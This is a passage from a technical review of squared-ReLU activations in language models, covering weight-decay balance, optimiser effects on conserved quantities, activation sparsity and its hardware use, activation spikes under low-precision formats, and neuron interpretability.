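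Their Theorem 3 covers any positively homogeneous activation function of degree p. It proves that this restricted problem has the same minimum value as an unrestricted problem with a suitable penalty on ‖w‖² + ‖u‖², and that rescaling turns the solutions of one into solutions of the other. The proof minimises (‖w‖² + ‖u‖²)/2 over a neuron's rescalings and finds a minimum proportional to

(‖w‖ᵖ‖u‖)^(2/(p+1)).

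With p = 2, this gives the exponent 2/3 and the balance ‖w‖² = 2‖u‖². For ReLU (p = 1), the exponent is 1.

The theorem also shows that the same penalty can have different effects with different activation functions. Kulick and colleagues normally use the Group Lasso, which is the sum of the lengths ‖u‖. For ReLU, with input weights of length 1, this is equivalent to ordinary weight decay. For squared ReLU, ordinary weight decay corresponds to the sum of ‖u‖^(2/3), which favours fewer neurons more strongly than the Group Lasso does.

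The equivalence concerns the best possible solutions, and Kulick and colleagues point out that it does not describe the path training takes. The path matters because ordinary weight decay shrinks weights gradually and reaches exact zeros only in the limit. The Group Lasso method instead subtracts a fixed amount from the length of u at each step and sets u to zero if nothing would remain, so it can remove a neuron after finitely many steps.

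Abdeljawad and Grohs (2021) used a different penalty in an earlier paper, *Integral representations of shallow neural network with Rectified Power Unit activation function*, which studies how large a network's weights must be to represent a given function. For single-output networks with activation ReLU^p, they penalise ‖w‖² + |u|^(2/p), where u is the output weight, but not the biases. For squared ReLU, this is ‖w‖² + |u|.

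Rescaling multiplies ‖w‖² by a² and divides |u| by a², so the penalty ‖w‖² + |u| is smallest when the rescaled terms are equal. Its minimum is 2‖w‖|u|^(1/2), where w and u are the weights before rescaling. If ‖w‖ = 1 before rescaling, the minimum is proportional to |u|^(1/2), whereas the penalty ‖w‖² + u² would give |u|^(2/3).

| Activation function and penalty | Balance | Smallest penalty | Extra cost of splitting in two |
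|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ‖w‖² + ‖u‖² | ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² | 2‖w‖‖u‖ | None |
| Squared ReLU, ‖w‖² + ‖u‖² | ‖w‖² = 2‖u‖² | 1.89(‖w‖²‖u‖)^(2/3) | 26% |
| Squared ReLU, ‖w‖² + \|u\| | ‖w‖² = \|u\| | 2(‖w‖²\|u\|)^(1/2) | 41% |

Abdeljawad and Grohs's result supports the general conclusion that such penalties favour fewer squared-ReLU neurons. Kulick and colleagues' result is the relevant one for L2 weight decay.

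### Finite steps and momentum

Real training takes steps of finite size. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η, without weight decay, changes Q by

η²(‖∂L/∂w‖² − 2‖∂L/∂u‖²).

The symmetry cancels the terms proportional to η, even when each step uses a random batch of data, because rescaling leaves the loss on every batch unchanged. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly halves the total drift in Q over a fixed training time ηT, where T is the number of steps.

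Finite steps shorten w relative to u when w is too long, and do the reverse when u is too long. In the example with input (1, 0.5), one step changes Q by −750η² for the original neuron, −19,875η² for the version with a = 2 and about +1,922η² for the version with a = 0.5. The drift vanishes at a ≈ 0.86, the scale that also minimizes ‖∂L/∂w‖² + ‖∂L/∂u‖². In this example, that is close to the weight-decay balance at a ≈ 0.83, but the two scales generally differ because the first depends on the gradients and the second on the lengths of the weights.

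Nguyen and Montúfar measured this kind of drift in a small language model. They trained a six-layer, character-level transformer on the works of Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. They tracked conserved quantities in the attention layers, which are differences between matrix products rather than between squared lengths. For comparison, they also tracked the corresponding sums, which gradient flow doesn't conserve.

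Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, particularly for the matrices that attention uses to compare tokens. In two layers, however, the differences for the other attention matrices did so only during the first 5,000 steps. Conservation can therefore be a reasonable approximation early in training but a poor one later, even with an optimiser close to gradient flow. Squared-ReLU layers may drift faster or slower, since their gradients depend on the weights differently.

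Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also breaks the conservation law. Głuch and Urbanke show that the symmetry still imposes an identity on the weights, but the identity now involves their accelerations, so Q need not stay constant. For ReLU and one idealised, frictionless form of momentum, they bound how far the difference between the squared lengths of adjacent layers can move. The bound grows with the square of the training time.

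### Adam, decoupled weight decay and Muon

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, breaks the law more directly. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so every weight tends to move by a similar amount per step. In the simplest case, each weight moves by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. All the gradients in the example are positive, so w·∂L/∂w becomes 3 + 4 = 7 and 2u·∂L/∂u becomes 2 × 2 = 4. Because these no longer cancel, the step changes Q by −6η to first order in η, whereas the first-order change under gradient descent is zero.

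Doubling w also slows its change of direction less under Adam than under gradient descent. The doubling halves the gradient for w, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent magnitude, so its step stays about the same size. Because w is now twice as long, that step turns it through about half the angle. Under gradient descent the step is halved too, so the angle falls to about a quarter.

AdamW, the usual way to combine Adam with weight decay, shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient step. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced this "decoupled" weight decay because an L2 penalty added to the loss works differently with Adam, which rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest. The shrinking alone multiplies Q by (1 − ηλ)² per step, much as in the theory, but Adam's gradient steps keep changing Q, so it need not settle at zero. AdamW also doesn't minimise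 the loss plus an L2 penalty, so the 2/3-power penalty no longer describes its objective exactly.

A rough calculation suggests a different balance for AdamW. Suppose its gradient steps have the same typical size for every weight and are unrelated to the current direction of the weights. If w and u have d coordinates each, each step adds about the same amount, proportional to η²d, to ‖w‖² and ‖u‖², while weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of each. These effects balance at the same norm for both vectors, giving a ratio of 1 instead of 1.41. This ratio is a guess that needs testing, because training on real data violates the second assumption: useful gradients often lengthen or shorten the weights systematically.

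Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts the proposed update to each weight matrix so that its singular values are all roughly equal. Each neuron's update then depends on the other neurons' gradients, so rescaling one neuron can change how the whole layer trains. The argument that Q is conserved for each neuron therefore fails for Muon too.

### Setting the scale by hand

A training method can also fix the lengths, which leaves no scaling to choose. nGPT, the normalised transformer, does this for both w and u, so a length ratio of 1 there is a design choice and not evidence about balancing. Kulick and colleagues normalise only the input weights, once per layer before pruning it. In their tests, repeating the normalisation during pruning could do harm.

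Fixing the norm of the input weights can reverse weight decay's bias toward fewer neurons. If ‖w‖ is always 1 and the penalty is ‖u‖², splitting a neuron into two equal halves cuts its total penalty in half, so weight decay favours many small neurons over a few large ones. The bias toward fewer neurons depends on weight decay acting on both w and u while their relative scale remains free.

### How to test the balance in a trained model

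Głuch and Urbanke tested conservation without weight decay in a small image classifier, and Nguyen and Montúfar tested it in attention layers. Their experiments do not show which ratio ‖w‖/‖u‖ a squared-ReLU language model reaches. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate this ratio for every neuron. Ratios clustered near 1.41 would support the L2 theory, and ratios clustered near 1 would support the rough calculation for AdamW.

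Such a test also needs the initial weights, because initialization alone can produce a ratio that looks like either outcome. If every weight starts with the same standard deviation, w and u start with about equal lengths. Another common scheme sets the variance of each weight to one divided by the number of inputs to its matrix. With four times as many neurons as input coordinates, ‖w‖ then starts near 1 and ‖u‖ near 0.5, a ratio of 2.

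The test also needs a long enough run. In the theory, t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With an average learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would leave 55% of the initial Q after 10,000 steps and about 0.25% after 100,000. A short run could therefore end before the network reaches balance, even if the theory were correct. The most informative experiment would start from several rescaled copies of the same network, train each with the same optimiser, and check whether their ratios converge.

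## Why are most squared-ReLU activations zero and a few very large?

Squaring creates no new zeros, because ReLU and squared ReLU are zero on the same pre-activations. If a trained squared-ReLU model has more or fewer exact zeros than a ReLU model, the cause must be the weights that training reached. (Strictly, a computer can also round the square of a very small number to zero.)

Before training, about half of all activations are zero. The initial weights are random and symmetric around zero, so a neuron without a bias is as likely to have a negative pre-activation as a positive one. Training then makes most pre-activations negative, as it does with several other activation functions. Squaring mainly affects the positive ones, widening the gap between small and large activations.

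### How many activations are zero after training

*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of zeros in a 7-billion-parameter squared-ReLU model at Meta rose during training from about 50% to between 84% and 98%, depending on the layer. The share rose fastest early in training. Individual neurons varied more than the layer averages, and some were zero on only about 20% of tokens. The paper does not explain the rise.

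*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shares of zeros in two other squared-ReLU models. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share rose from about 50% to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that combines attention, Mamba and feed-forward layers, it averaged 92.7%. That share varied little between texts, since the lowest average among 256 batches was 91.8%.

Plain ReLU can produce just as many zeros. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports 96–97% zeros in OPT, an older family of language models that use ReLU. OPT's data and training differ from Nemotron's, so these figures don't show which function leads to more zeros.

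*Bug or Feature²* allows a fairer comparison because it changes only the activation function. The table gives the share of negative pre-activations in the four networks that trained successfully with squared ReLU. GPT-nano is a language model with 124 million parameters, and the other three classify images. LayerNorm is a form of normalisation that also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates.

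| Network | ReLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-nano | 89.0% | 84.2% |
| MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| Small network with root-mean-square normalisation | 68.4% | 65.3% |
| Small network with LayerNorm | 68.6% | 62.5% |

Squared ReLU had slightly fewer negative pre-activations in all four. The gaps are small and other training set-ups might reverse them, but nothing here suggests that squaring increases the number of exact zeros. So the main question is why training makes pre-activations negative.

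### Why training makes pre-activations negative

*Bug or Feature²* proposes that a negative drift in the weights early in training causes this pattern. In this account, a new network's output weights are random, so each neuron contributes noise unrelated to the right answer, which increases the error on average. An active neuron adds less noise when its pre-activation falls, so gradient descent tends to lower the pre-activation.

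A network with one layer of neurons makes this precise. Suppose its output is f = Σⱼuⱼσ(zⱼ) and the loss is ½‖f − y‖², where y is the target. The gradient at neuron i's pre-activation is

σ′(zᵢ) (Σⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ) σ(zⱼ) − uᵢ·y).

The output weights are independent random vectors with mean zero. On average, uᵢ·y is therefore zero, and so is uᵢ·uⱼ for any two different neurons. Only the term with j = i remains, which leaves an average gradient of

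E‖uᵢ‖² σ(zᵢ) σ′(zᵢ),

where E‖uᵢ‖² is the average squared length of uᵢ. For an active ReLU neuron, this equals E‖uᵢ‖²zᵢ. It is positive, and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so zᵢ falls.

The paper proves the result for ReLU networks of any depth, in which the terms for different neurons are zero or positive on average. The proof covers squared error and, approximately, cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. There is no proof for squared ReLU, but the same one-layer calculation gives 2E‖uᵢ‖²zᵢ³, which is also positive. Divided by E‖uᵢ‖², the downward push at z = 5 is 250 for squared ReLU and 5 for ReLU. At z = 0.1, it is 0.002 for squared ReLU and 0.1 for ReLU. The push for squared ReLU almost vanishes before the pre-activation reaches zero, which might be why squared ReLU ended up with slightly fewer negative pre-activations.

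Only inputs that activate a neuron push its pre-activation down, which leaves open why the neuron becomes inactive on most inputs. A gradient step that lowers the pre-activation on an input x subtracts a positive multiple of x from w, so the pre-activation on another input x′ changes by a negative multiple of x·x′. Averaged over random pairs of inputs, x·x′ equals the squared length of the average input, which is never negative. So if the inputs share a common direction, lowering the pre-activation on some of them tends to lower it on the others.

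In the networks the paper analyses, each layer after the first receives the previous layer's activations, which are never negative, so its inputs all point in broadly the same direction and its weights drift below zero. In a transformer, only the second feed-forward matrix, W₂, receives activations. The first matrix, W₁, determines which activations are zero, but its inputs are normalised token vectors with both positive and negative coordinates. The argument can still apply to W₁ if those vectors have enough in common, but the paper's proof doesn't establish this.

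Several experiments support the drift account. In a small network trained on random inputs and targets, the weights drifted negative in the layers that received activations, but not in the first layer. Batch normalisation, which shifts each channel to an average of zero over a batch of data, reduced the effect. In a ReLU image classifier that used it, only 43.6% of pre-activations were negative.

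In MaxViT-Tiny with GELU, however, 70.5% of pre-activations were negative even though the weights drifted slightly upwards, so something other than negative weight drift can produce negative pre-activations. The proof also applies only at initialisation, though the paper argues informally that the effect persists because most of the drift happens in the first steps, while the loss is large.

### Other possible causes

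Neurons getting stuck at zero does not seem to be the main reason most activations are zero. ReLU and squared ReLU pass no gradient back when the pre-activation is negative, so neurons might become inactive on more and more inputs and fail to recover. If this were the main cause, activation functions that pass a gradient below zero should lead to fewer negative pre-activations. *Bug or Feature²* tested three of them in GPT-nano, and the share of negative pre-activations was practically the same as ReLU's 89.0%. It was 89.3% with GELU, 89.2% with NoisyReLU, which adds noise to negative pre-activations during training, and 89.1% with a version of ReLU that uses a smooth function's slope in the backward pass.

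Mirzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale. They replaced GELU with ReLU in Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it a little further. The distribution of pre-activations barely changed, but 94% of activations became zero. Most pre-activations must therefore have been negative before the switch, even though GELU passed gradients through them during the original training. Llama, which has gated layers, reached only 62% after a similar change, so the architecture or the training recipe also matters.

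Weight decay isn't necessary either. GPT-nano trained without it still reached 84.2% with squared ReLU. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that weight decay favours fewer neurons but not fewer active tokens per neuron.

Unlike ReLU, squared ReLU has a vanishing slope just above zero, which could either increase or reduce the number of zeros. Inputs that barely activate a neuron have little influence on its weights, so its weights might align with the inputs that activate it strongly, leaving it inactive on the rest. That would increase the number of zeros. But the small slope also weakens the updates that would move a small positive pre-activation below zero, which would reduce the number. Squared ReLU's lower shares of zeros in the controlled comparison suggest that the vanishing slope is not the main reason for high sparsity.

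None of these experiments isolates the effect of the slope. A direct test would keep squared ReLU in the forward pass but use ReLU's constant slope in the backward pass. If the share of zeros rose from 84% to 89%, the small slope would explain the difference between the two functions.

Language models also seem to lose little when most activations are zero. *Bug or Feature²* forced different levels of sparsity on GPT-nano with GELU by keeping only the largest activations. The test loss was 3.279 with about 11% zeros, 3.277 with 77% and 3.286 with 91%. Training would therefore do little to reverse a drift towards zeros, although this doesn't explain what starts the drift. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes several attempts at a theory and notes that the field still lacks a unified account.

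### Active neurons that contribute almost nothing

Some neurons are active but add so little that a model could skip them. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures sparsity by counting a neuron as inactive on a token if the length of its contribution, ‖u‖σ(z), is below a threshold ε.

To choose ε, they measure how much the layer's output would change without the inactive neurons:

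error = ‖sum of the skipped contributions‖ / ‖layer output‖.

Suppose four neurons contribute 50, 3, −2 and 1 to a single output, for a total of 52. With ε = 5, the last three count as inactive. Leaving them out removes 2 of the 52, an error of about 4%, at a sparsity of 75%. Zhang and colleagues set a limit on the average error and use the largest ε that stays within it.

Rescaling a neuron can move its activation across a fixed threshold, but it leaves ‖u‖σ(z) unchanged. The error measure can also be compared across models whose layer outputs differ in size. If every contribution doubles, the numerator and denominator of the error both double, so the method doubles ε.

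The same issue affects methods that train models to be sparse. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the average activation size in gated layers with ReLU. A network can lower such a penalty by shrinking its input weights and enlarging its output weights, without setting any more activations to zero. Weight decay limits this because it penalises the larger output weights.

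Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They gave the ungated models 8,192 neurons per layer and the gated ones 5,376 to keep the parameter counts equal. The average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 50.53% for SwiGLU, 50.48% for squared ReLU, 50.36% for ReGLU and 48.85% for ReLU. The first three are too close to rank from single runs.

Squared ReLU gave the best trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Skipping nearly 90% of its neurons on each token reduced performance by less than 0.1%. At 95% sparsity, its error was about 0.2, and the error for ReLU and ReGLU was almost twice that.

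Squaring increases the ratio between large and small activations, so for similar pre-activations and output weights, fewer neurons account for most of the layer's output. This is consistent with the finding that squared ReLU has slightly fewer exact zeros.

### How much time and memory the zeros save

Graphics processors can skip zeros only in certain patterns, so a layer with 95% zeros does not run 20 times faster. NVIDIA's chips support 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four consecutive values are nonzero. In theory, this can double the speed of a matrix multiplication, and Haziza and colleagues measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.7 times.

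Haziza and colleagues kept only the two largest squared-ReLU activations in each group of four, which discarded about 1% of the nonzero values. This is close to the 0.95% expected by chance if 10% of activations are nonzero and their positions are independent. At the start of training, when 50% are nonzero, the same calculation gives 19%, so they trained without discarding any values for the first 1,000 steps. When a group has more than two nonzero values, which ones are discarded also depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale.

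The backward pass was harder, because one of its multiplications requires the pattern to hold for each neuron across consecutive tokens. A neuron that is zero on 99% of tokens may still be active on ten tokens in a row. Haziza and colleagues therefore shuffled the tokens before the layer and restored their order afterwards. They also processed the least sparse 5% of neurons separately and in full.

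To check the effect on quality, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 63 billion tokens.

| Training method | Final value |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, no skipping | 2.654 |
| Squared ReLU, no skipping | 2.651 |
| Squared ReLU, full 2:4 method | 2.652 |
| Without the 1,000 ordinary steps at the start | 2.657 |
| With a naive backward pass | 2.682 |
| Without shuffling the tokens | 2.919 |

These values are almost certainly losses, although the paper calls them perplexities. A perplexity of 2.65 would be implausibly low for such a model, whereas a loss of 2.65 corresponds to a perplexity of about 14. The full method left quality essentially unchanged.

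SwiGLU and squared ReLU also performed almost equally with the same number of parameters and the same training settings. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found SwiGLU ahead by 0.4–0.9% in nGPT, which would be a difference of 0.010 or more here. Haziza and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found near-ties in transformers without nGPT's weight normalisation. These results make it more plausible that SwiGLU's lead depends on nGPT's set-up, but they aren't conclusive because each model was trained only once.

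The method made feed-forward layers up to 1.3 times faster in benchmarks of the individual operations. Haziza and colleagues had not yet measured a full training run, and their quality tests only simulated the 2:4 pattern.

In their 2026 follow-up, Madhyastha and colleagues aimed to skip more of the zeros. They grouped similar neurons and used a router to choose which groups process each token, which allows a pattern with at least 87.5% zeros. They also made the weights 2:4 sparse so that all six matrix multiplications in the layer's forward and backward passes could skip zeros. In benchmarks, multiplications with the sparser activation pattern ran about six times faster.

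Sparse training reduced quality somewhat, so the models trained with sparse steps first and ordinary steps afterward. The 1-billion-parameter model took 30,000 steps of each kind and reached a loss of 2.755, compared with 2.758 for ordinary training alone. The 7-billion-parameter model took 10,000 sparse and 38,000 ordinary steps and reached 1.866, compared with 1.863. Average benchmark scores were also almost identical.

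The claimed gains in total training speed are less certain. The abstract gives a speedup of 1.4 to 1.7 times, while the results give 1.35 for the smaller model and 1.39 for the larger one. All are estimates from benchmarks of individual operations. The smaller model's figure follows from the estimate that a sparse step runs 2.2 times faster. But if ordinary training of the larger model also took 48,000 steps, its speedup could be at most 48/38, or about 1.26, even if the sparse steps took no time. With sparse steps 2.2 times faster, it would be about 1.13.

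Memory is easier to save, because storage doesn't require the zeros to follow a special pattern. Training has to keep the activations for the backward pass. Zhu and colleagues store one bit per activation to mark whether it is zero, and the full 16-bit value only if it isn't. When 92.7% of activations are zero, this takes about 2.2 bits per activation, less than a seventh of the original 16. Total memory per token fell by about 30% in both of their models, with at most 1% more running time at practical text lengths. The stored values are exact, so the method doesn't affect what the model learns.

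When a model generates text, it can skip the output weights of inactive neurons. Mirzadeh and colleagues calculated that this reduces OPT's arithmetic per token by 32%. To skip the input weights too, a program must predict which neurons will be inactive before computing their pre-activations. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to make this prediction and estimated that squared ReLU could save 56% of the total arithmetic, with less than a 1% loss of performance.

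Processing many tokens together reduces the benefit, because the program can skip a neuron's weights only if the neuron is inactive on every token. If a neuron has a 90% chance of being inactive on each token, independently of the others, the chance that it is inactive on all of them is 43% for eight tokens and about 0.1% for 64.

### Where the largest activations come from

In GPT-nano, a few activations were far larger than the rest, especially in the early layers. *Bug or Feature²* reports these spikes for every activation function tested, but squared ReLU made them much larger. The table gives the largest activation in layer 2, where the biggest spike occurred, and the pre-activation that produces it.

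| Activation function | Test loss | Largest activation | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.290 | 42 | 42 |
| GELU | 3.260 | 43 | 43 |
| Squared ReLU, run 1 | 3.251 | 1,055 | 32 |
| Squared ReLU, run 2 | 3.233 | 249 | 16 |
| Squared ReLU, run 3 | 3.236 | 178 | 13 |

The pre-activations behind the squared-ReLU spikes were smaller than ReLU's. Squaring alone therefore accounts for the larger spikes, because 32² is over 1,000.

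All three squared-ReLU runs had a lower loss than the one ReLU run and the one GELU run. Of the three, the run with the largest spike had the highest loss, but the run with the second-largest spike had the lowest. Three runs are too few to tell whether spikes harm the model.

The spikes arise when a few tokens match a neuron's input weights unusually well. The vectors entering the layer had no unusually large coordinates, and the output weights were not unusually large. Based on the average spread of the weights in these layers, a typical input weight vector w has a length of about 4.6. A normalised input with 768 coordinates has a length of about 27.7, so without learned gains the largest possible pre-activation is about 127. A pre-activation of 32 then requires a cosine of about 0.25 between w and the input, which is modest but would be seven standard deviations from the average for random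 vectors.

It remains unclear why particular tokens match so well. The researchers also examined six published models and found distinct early spikes in the language models GPT-2 and BERT, but not in four vision models. They suggest that the spikes may come from tokens with a special role, such as the first token of a text.

Gated layers have large activations too. *ReQAT* (2026), which trains language models with 4-bit numbers, identifies the activations of SwiGLU layers as a particular source of error. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two projections of the same input, so its activation can also grow quadratically.

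### When large activations cause training to fail

Two of the image classifiers in *Bug or Feature²* did no better than random guessing when they used squared ReLU. A five-layer network without normalisation and a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation both scored 10% on a ten-class task. With ReLU, they reached 46.6% and 93.8%.

Repeated squaring probably explains the first failure. Without biases, doubling the input to one squared-ReLU layer quadruples its output, and each later layer squares that factor. After five layers, the output is 2³² (about 4 billion) times as large. Halving the input shrinks the output by the same factor. Root-mean-square normalisation before each layer removes these changes in scale. With it, the network reached 48.0%, slightly better than the 44.7% for ReLU.

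ResNet-18 has normalisation, but its standard design applies the last activation function in each block after the residual addition. Using squared ReLU there also squares the values that bypass the block, so they can grow or shrink repeatedly as they pass through the network. A transformer avoids this by applying the activation function inside the feed-forward layer, before the addition.

### Low-precision numbers and clipping

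The size of a spike doesn't measure how much a neuron matters, because that size depends on the neuron's arbitrary scale. For example, rescaling with a = ½ would reduce an activation of 1,055 to about 264 without changing the neuron's contribution.

Spike size does matter numerically. *TWEO* (2025) notes that a common 8-bit number format only covers values up to 448, and that activations above 1,000 can overflow and make the training loss explode. Without a scale factor, the spike of 1,055 would exceed the format's limit, but the rescaled spike would fit.

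Rescaling can't change the ratio between a neuron's largest and smaller activations, and squaring widens that ratio. This matters most with 4-bit numbers. A common 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes, the largest of which is 6 and the smallest above zero 0.5. If several activations share one scale factor, those below about 1/24 of the largest round to zero. That cutoff corresponds to a pre-activation about 1/24 of the largest under ReLU and about one-fifth of the largest under squared ReLU.

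*ReQAT* reduces the problem for SwiGLU by rotating small blocks of activations before rounding them, which spreads a spike over several numbers. The same method would work for squared ReLU because the rotation comes after the activation function, so the output weights can absorb its inverse.

Clipping removes spikes more directly but changes the function that the layer computes. In GPT-nano, clipping squared ReLU at 50 gave a loss of 3.236 in all three runs, while the unclipped runs ranged from 3.233 to 3.251. Clipping made the loss more predictable without clearly improving on the best runs. Lowering the limit to 15 gave a loss of 3.242, which is 0.006 worse but still within the range of the unclipped runs, so it is only weak evidence that the lower limit removes useful information.

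Clipping helped more in the vision transformer. MaxViT-Tiny reached 69.6% accuracy with ReLU and 62.4% with squared ReLU, and clipping squared ReLU's output at 50 raised its accuracy to 69.3%. Very large activations therefore seem to account for most of squared ReLU's disadvantage in this model. The researchers chose the limits of 15 and 50 by looking at the spikes in GPT-nano, so the best limit for other models may differ.

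## Does squared ReLU make individual neurons easier to interpret?

No published experiment appears to compare the interpretability of squared-ReLU neurons with that of other neurons in matched language models. There are theoretical reasons to expect either answer, and the closest experiments use other activation functions.

"Easier to interpret" can mean that a layer's function determines its neurons, apart from their order and scale, that each neuron responds to a single feature (is monosemantic), or that a neuron's effect on the output can be read from its weights. None of these properties guarantees the others.

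At typical weights, a squared-ReLU layer's function determines its neurons, because rotating them into one another changes the output. But the neurons need not be monosemantic. Suppose the features are the two input coordinates, each equal to 0 or 1, and the neurons have input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The neuron (1, 1) responds to either feature, while the neuron (1, −1) responds to the first feature only when the second is absent.

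*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022) describes two ways in which neurons become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in this example. Or they may be in superposition, with overlapping directions, because there are more features than neurons. Both can happen even when the neurons are unique, because uniqueness only means that nobody can realign the neurons after training without changing the function.

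Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Softmax Linear Units*. They call the neurons a "privileged basis" because the activation function acts on each one separately, and say that this makes alignment with features plausible but not certain. Having a privileged basis also gives squared ReLU no advantage over its main alternatives, since ReLU has the same intertwiners and GELU's only reorder the neurons.

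### Are neurons more interpretable than mixtures of neurons?

An experiment in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* removed ReLU from image classifiers to test whether an activation function makes individual neurons more interpretable than mixtures of neurons. Because the activation function was ReLU, the experiment applies to squared ReLU only by analogy.

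The researchers counted interpretable units with network dissection, a method from Bau and colleagues. It uses images with every pixel labelled for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each channel, it marks the places where the activation is in the channel's top 0.5%, then divides the overlap between the marked area and each labelled concept by their combined area. If the result is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept. This is a lenient test, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels.

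The researchers created mixtures by multiplying the channels' recorded activations by a random rotation matrix, without changing the network. They also tried partial rotations, from no rotation up to the full one. The activations came from the outputs of residual blocks in three models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

| Model | ReLU on the measured output? | Interpretable units as rotation increases |
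|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU | No | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

The first two rows agree with the symmetry argument. With ReLU, individual channels were more interpretable than mixtures, as Bau and colleagues had found in an older network, but they had no advantage without ReLU. The two models without ReLU on the measured output also had far fewer interpretable units overall.

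Other results fit the theory less well. It doesn't explain why rotation increased the count in ConvNeXt. When the researchers repeated the test inside the residual blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation even in the ordinary ResNet-50, a result they call surprising. The evidence is therefore weakest inside residual blocks, where a transformer's feed-forward neurons also sit.

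Anyone repeating the experiment with squared ReLU would have to account for the neurons' arbitrary scales. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its own score, because the threshold is a percentage of its own activations, but it does change the mixtures. If two neurons have activations of 25 and 36, doubling the first neuron's input weights raises its activation to 100, so it then makes up most of an equal mixture. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before rotating would remove this problem.

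### How squaring changes interference

Squaring can make a neuron's strong activations easier to attribute to a single feature. Suppose feature A gives a neuron a pre-activation of 1, while an unrelated feature B gives 0.2 because its direction overlaps slightly with the neuron's input weights. ReLU outputs 1 for A and 0.2 for B, while squared ReLU outputs 1 and 0.04.

| Features present | ReLU | Squared ReLU |
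|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| A and B | 1.2 | 1.44 |

When the features occur separately, the ratio of signal to disturbance is 5 to 1 with ReLU and 25 to 1 with squared ReLU. But when they occur together, squaring makes the disturbance worse, because B changes the activation by 0.44 instead of 0.2.

Which effect matters more depends on how often A is present when B is. Call this share q, and measure the harm by the average squared error that B causes. Squaring reduces the harm if

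(1 − q) × 0.04² + q × 0.44² < 0.2²,

which holds when q is below 20%. For a disturbance of size d between 0 and 1, the limit is (1 − d)/4. If B instead gives −0.2, both functions remove it when it occurs alone, so squaring has only the disadvantage.

Most specific features of text are rare and seldom occur together, so squaring should usually make small positive overlaps less harmful. With fixed weights, this makes neurons more selective. But during training, the network can learn to store more overlapping features, because superposition now causes less interference. Squaring could therefore make the neurons of a trained network either easier or harder to interpret.

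Squaring could greatly reduce the disturbance from overlapping features. To keep the disturbance from a lone feature below 0.04, a ReLU neuron needs an overlap below 0.04, while a squared-ReLU neuron only needs one below 0.2. In 768 dimensions, about 27% of random pairs of directions overlap by more than 0.04 in absolute value, but fewer than one in ten million overlap by more than 0.2. This still allows only limited superposition, because disturbances add up before squaring. If five features are active together and each contributes 0.2 before squaring, they produce the same activation as A.

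A negative bias suppresses small disturbances more completely. With a bias of −0.2, a ReLU neuron gives 0.8 for A and exactly 0 for B. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that their more monosemantic networks had moderately negative biases. They used this finding to make small networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss. Squared-ReLU models such as Nemotron 3 Nano have no biases in these layers, so this mechanism doesn't directly apply to them.

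### Neurons that respond to combinations

Squaring also makes a neuron respond disproportionately to combinations of features. With w = (1, 1), the activation is 1 when either feature is present alone and 4 when both are. A ReLU neuron would give 1 and 2. The difference comes from the product term in

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂.

The neuron therefore partly detects whether both features are present together. Describing it as a detector of each feature separately would account for only half of its activation when both occur. The share from product terms grows with the number of features. If ten features each have a weight of 1, the activation is 1 when one feature is present and 100 when all ten are, and the product terms supply 90 of the 100.

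A bias of −1 would make the neuron an exact conjunction detector for features that are 0 or 1, with an activation of 0 when one feature is present and 1 when both are. A ReLU neuron with the same bias does the same. In neurons without a bias, squaring makes the response to combinations of features disproportionately strong.

Squaring makes it harder to say how much each feature contributes to a neuron's activation. If two features each have value 1 and weight 1, and the neuron has no bias, its activation is (1 + 1)² = 4. Adding the first feature raises the activation by 1 if the second is absent, but by 3 if it is present. A common shortcut estimates each feature's contribution by multiplying its value by the gradient with respect to it. Both gradients are 4 here, so the shortcut assigns 4 to each feature, and the total of 8 is twice the actual activation. This factor of 2 appears in every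 squared-ReLU neuron without a bias, because the function is homogeneous of degree 2.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the same double counting in gated layers by halving the gradient through the multiplication. Doing this for the squared-ReLU neuron assigns 2 to each feature, so the parts add up to 4. This is a reasonable way to divide the activation, but it doesn't show that half of the activation depends on both features being present.

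### What the weights reveal

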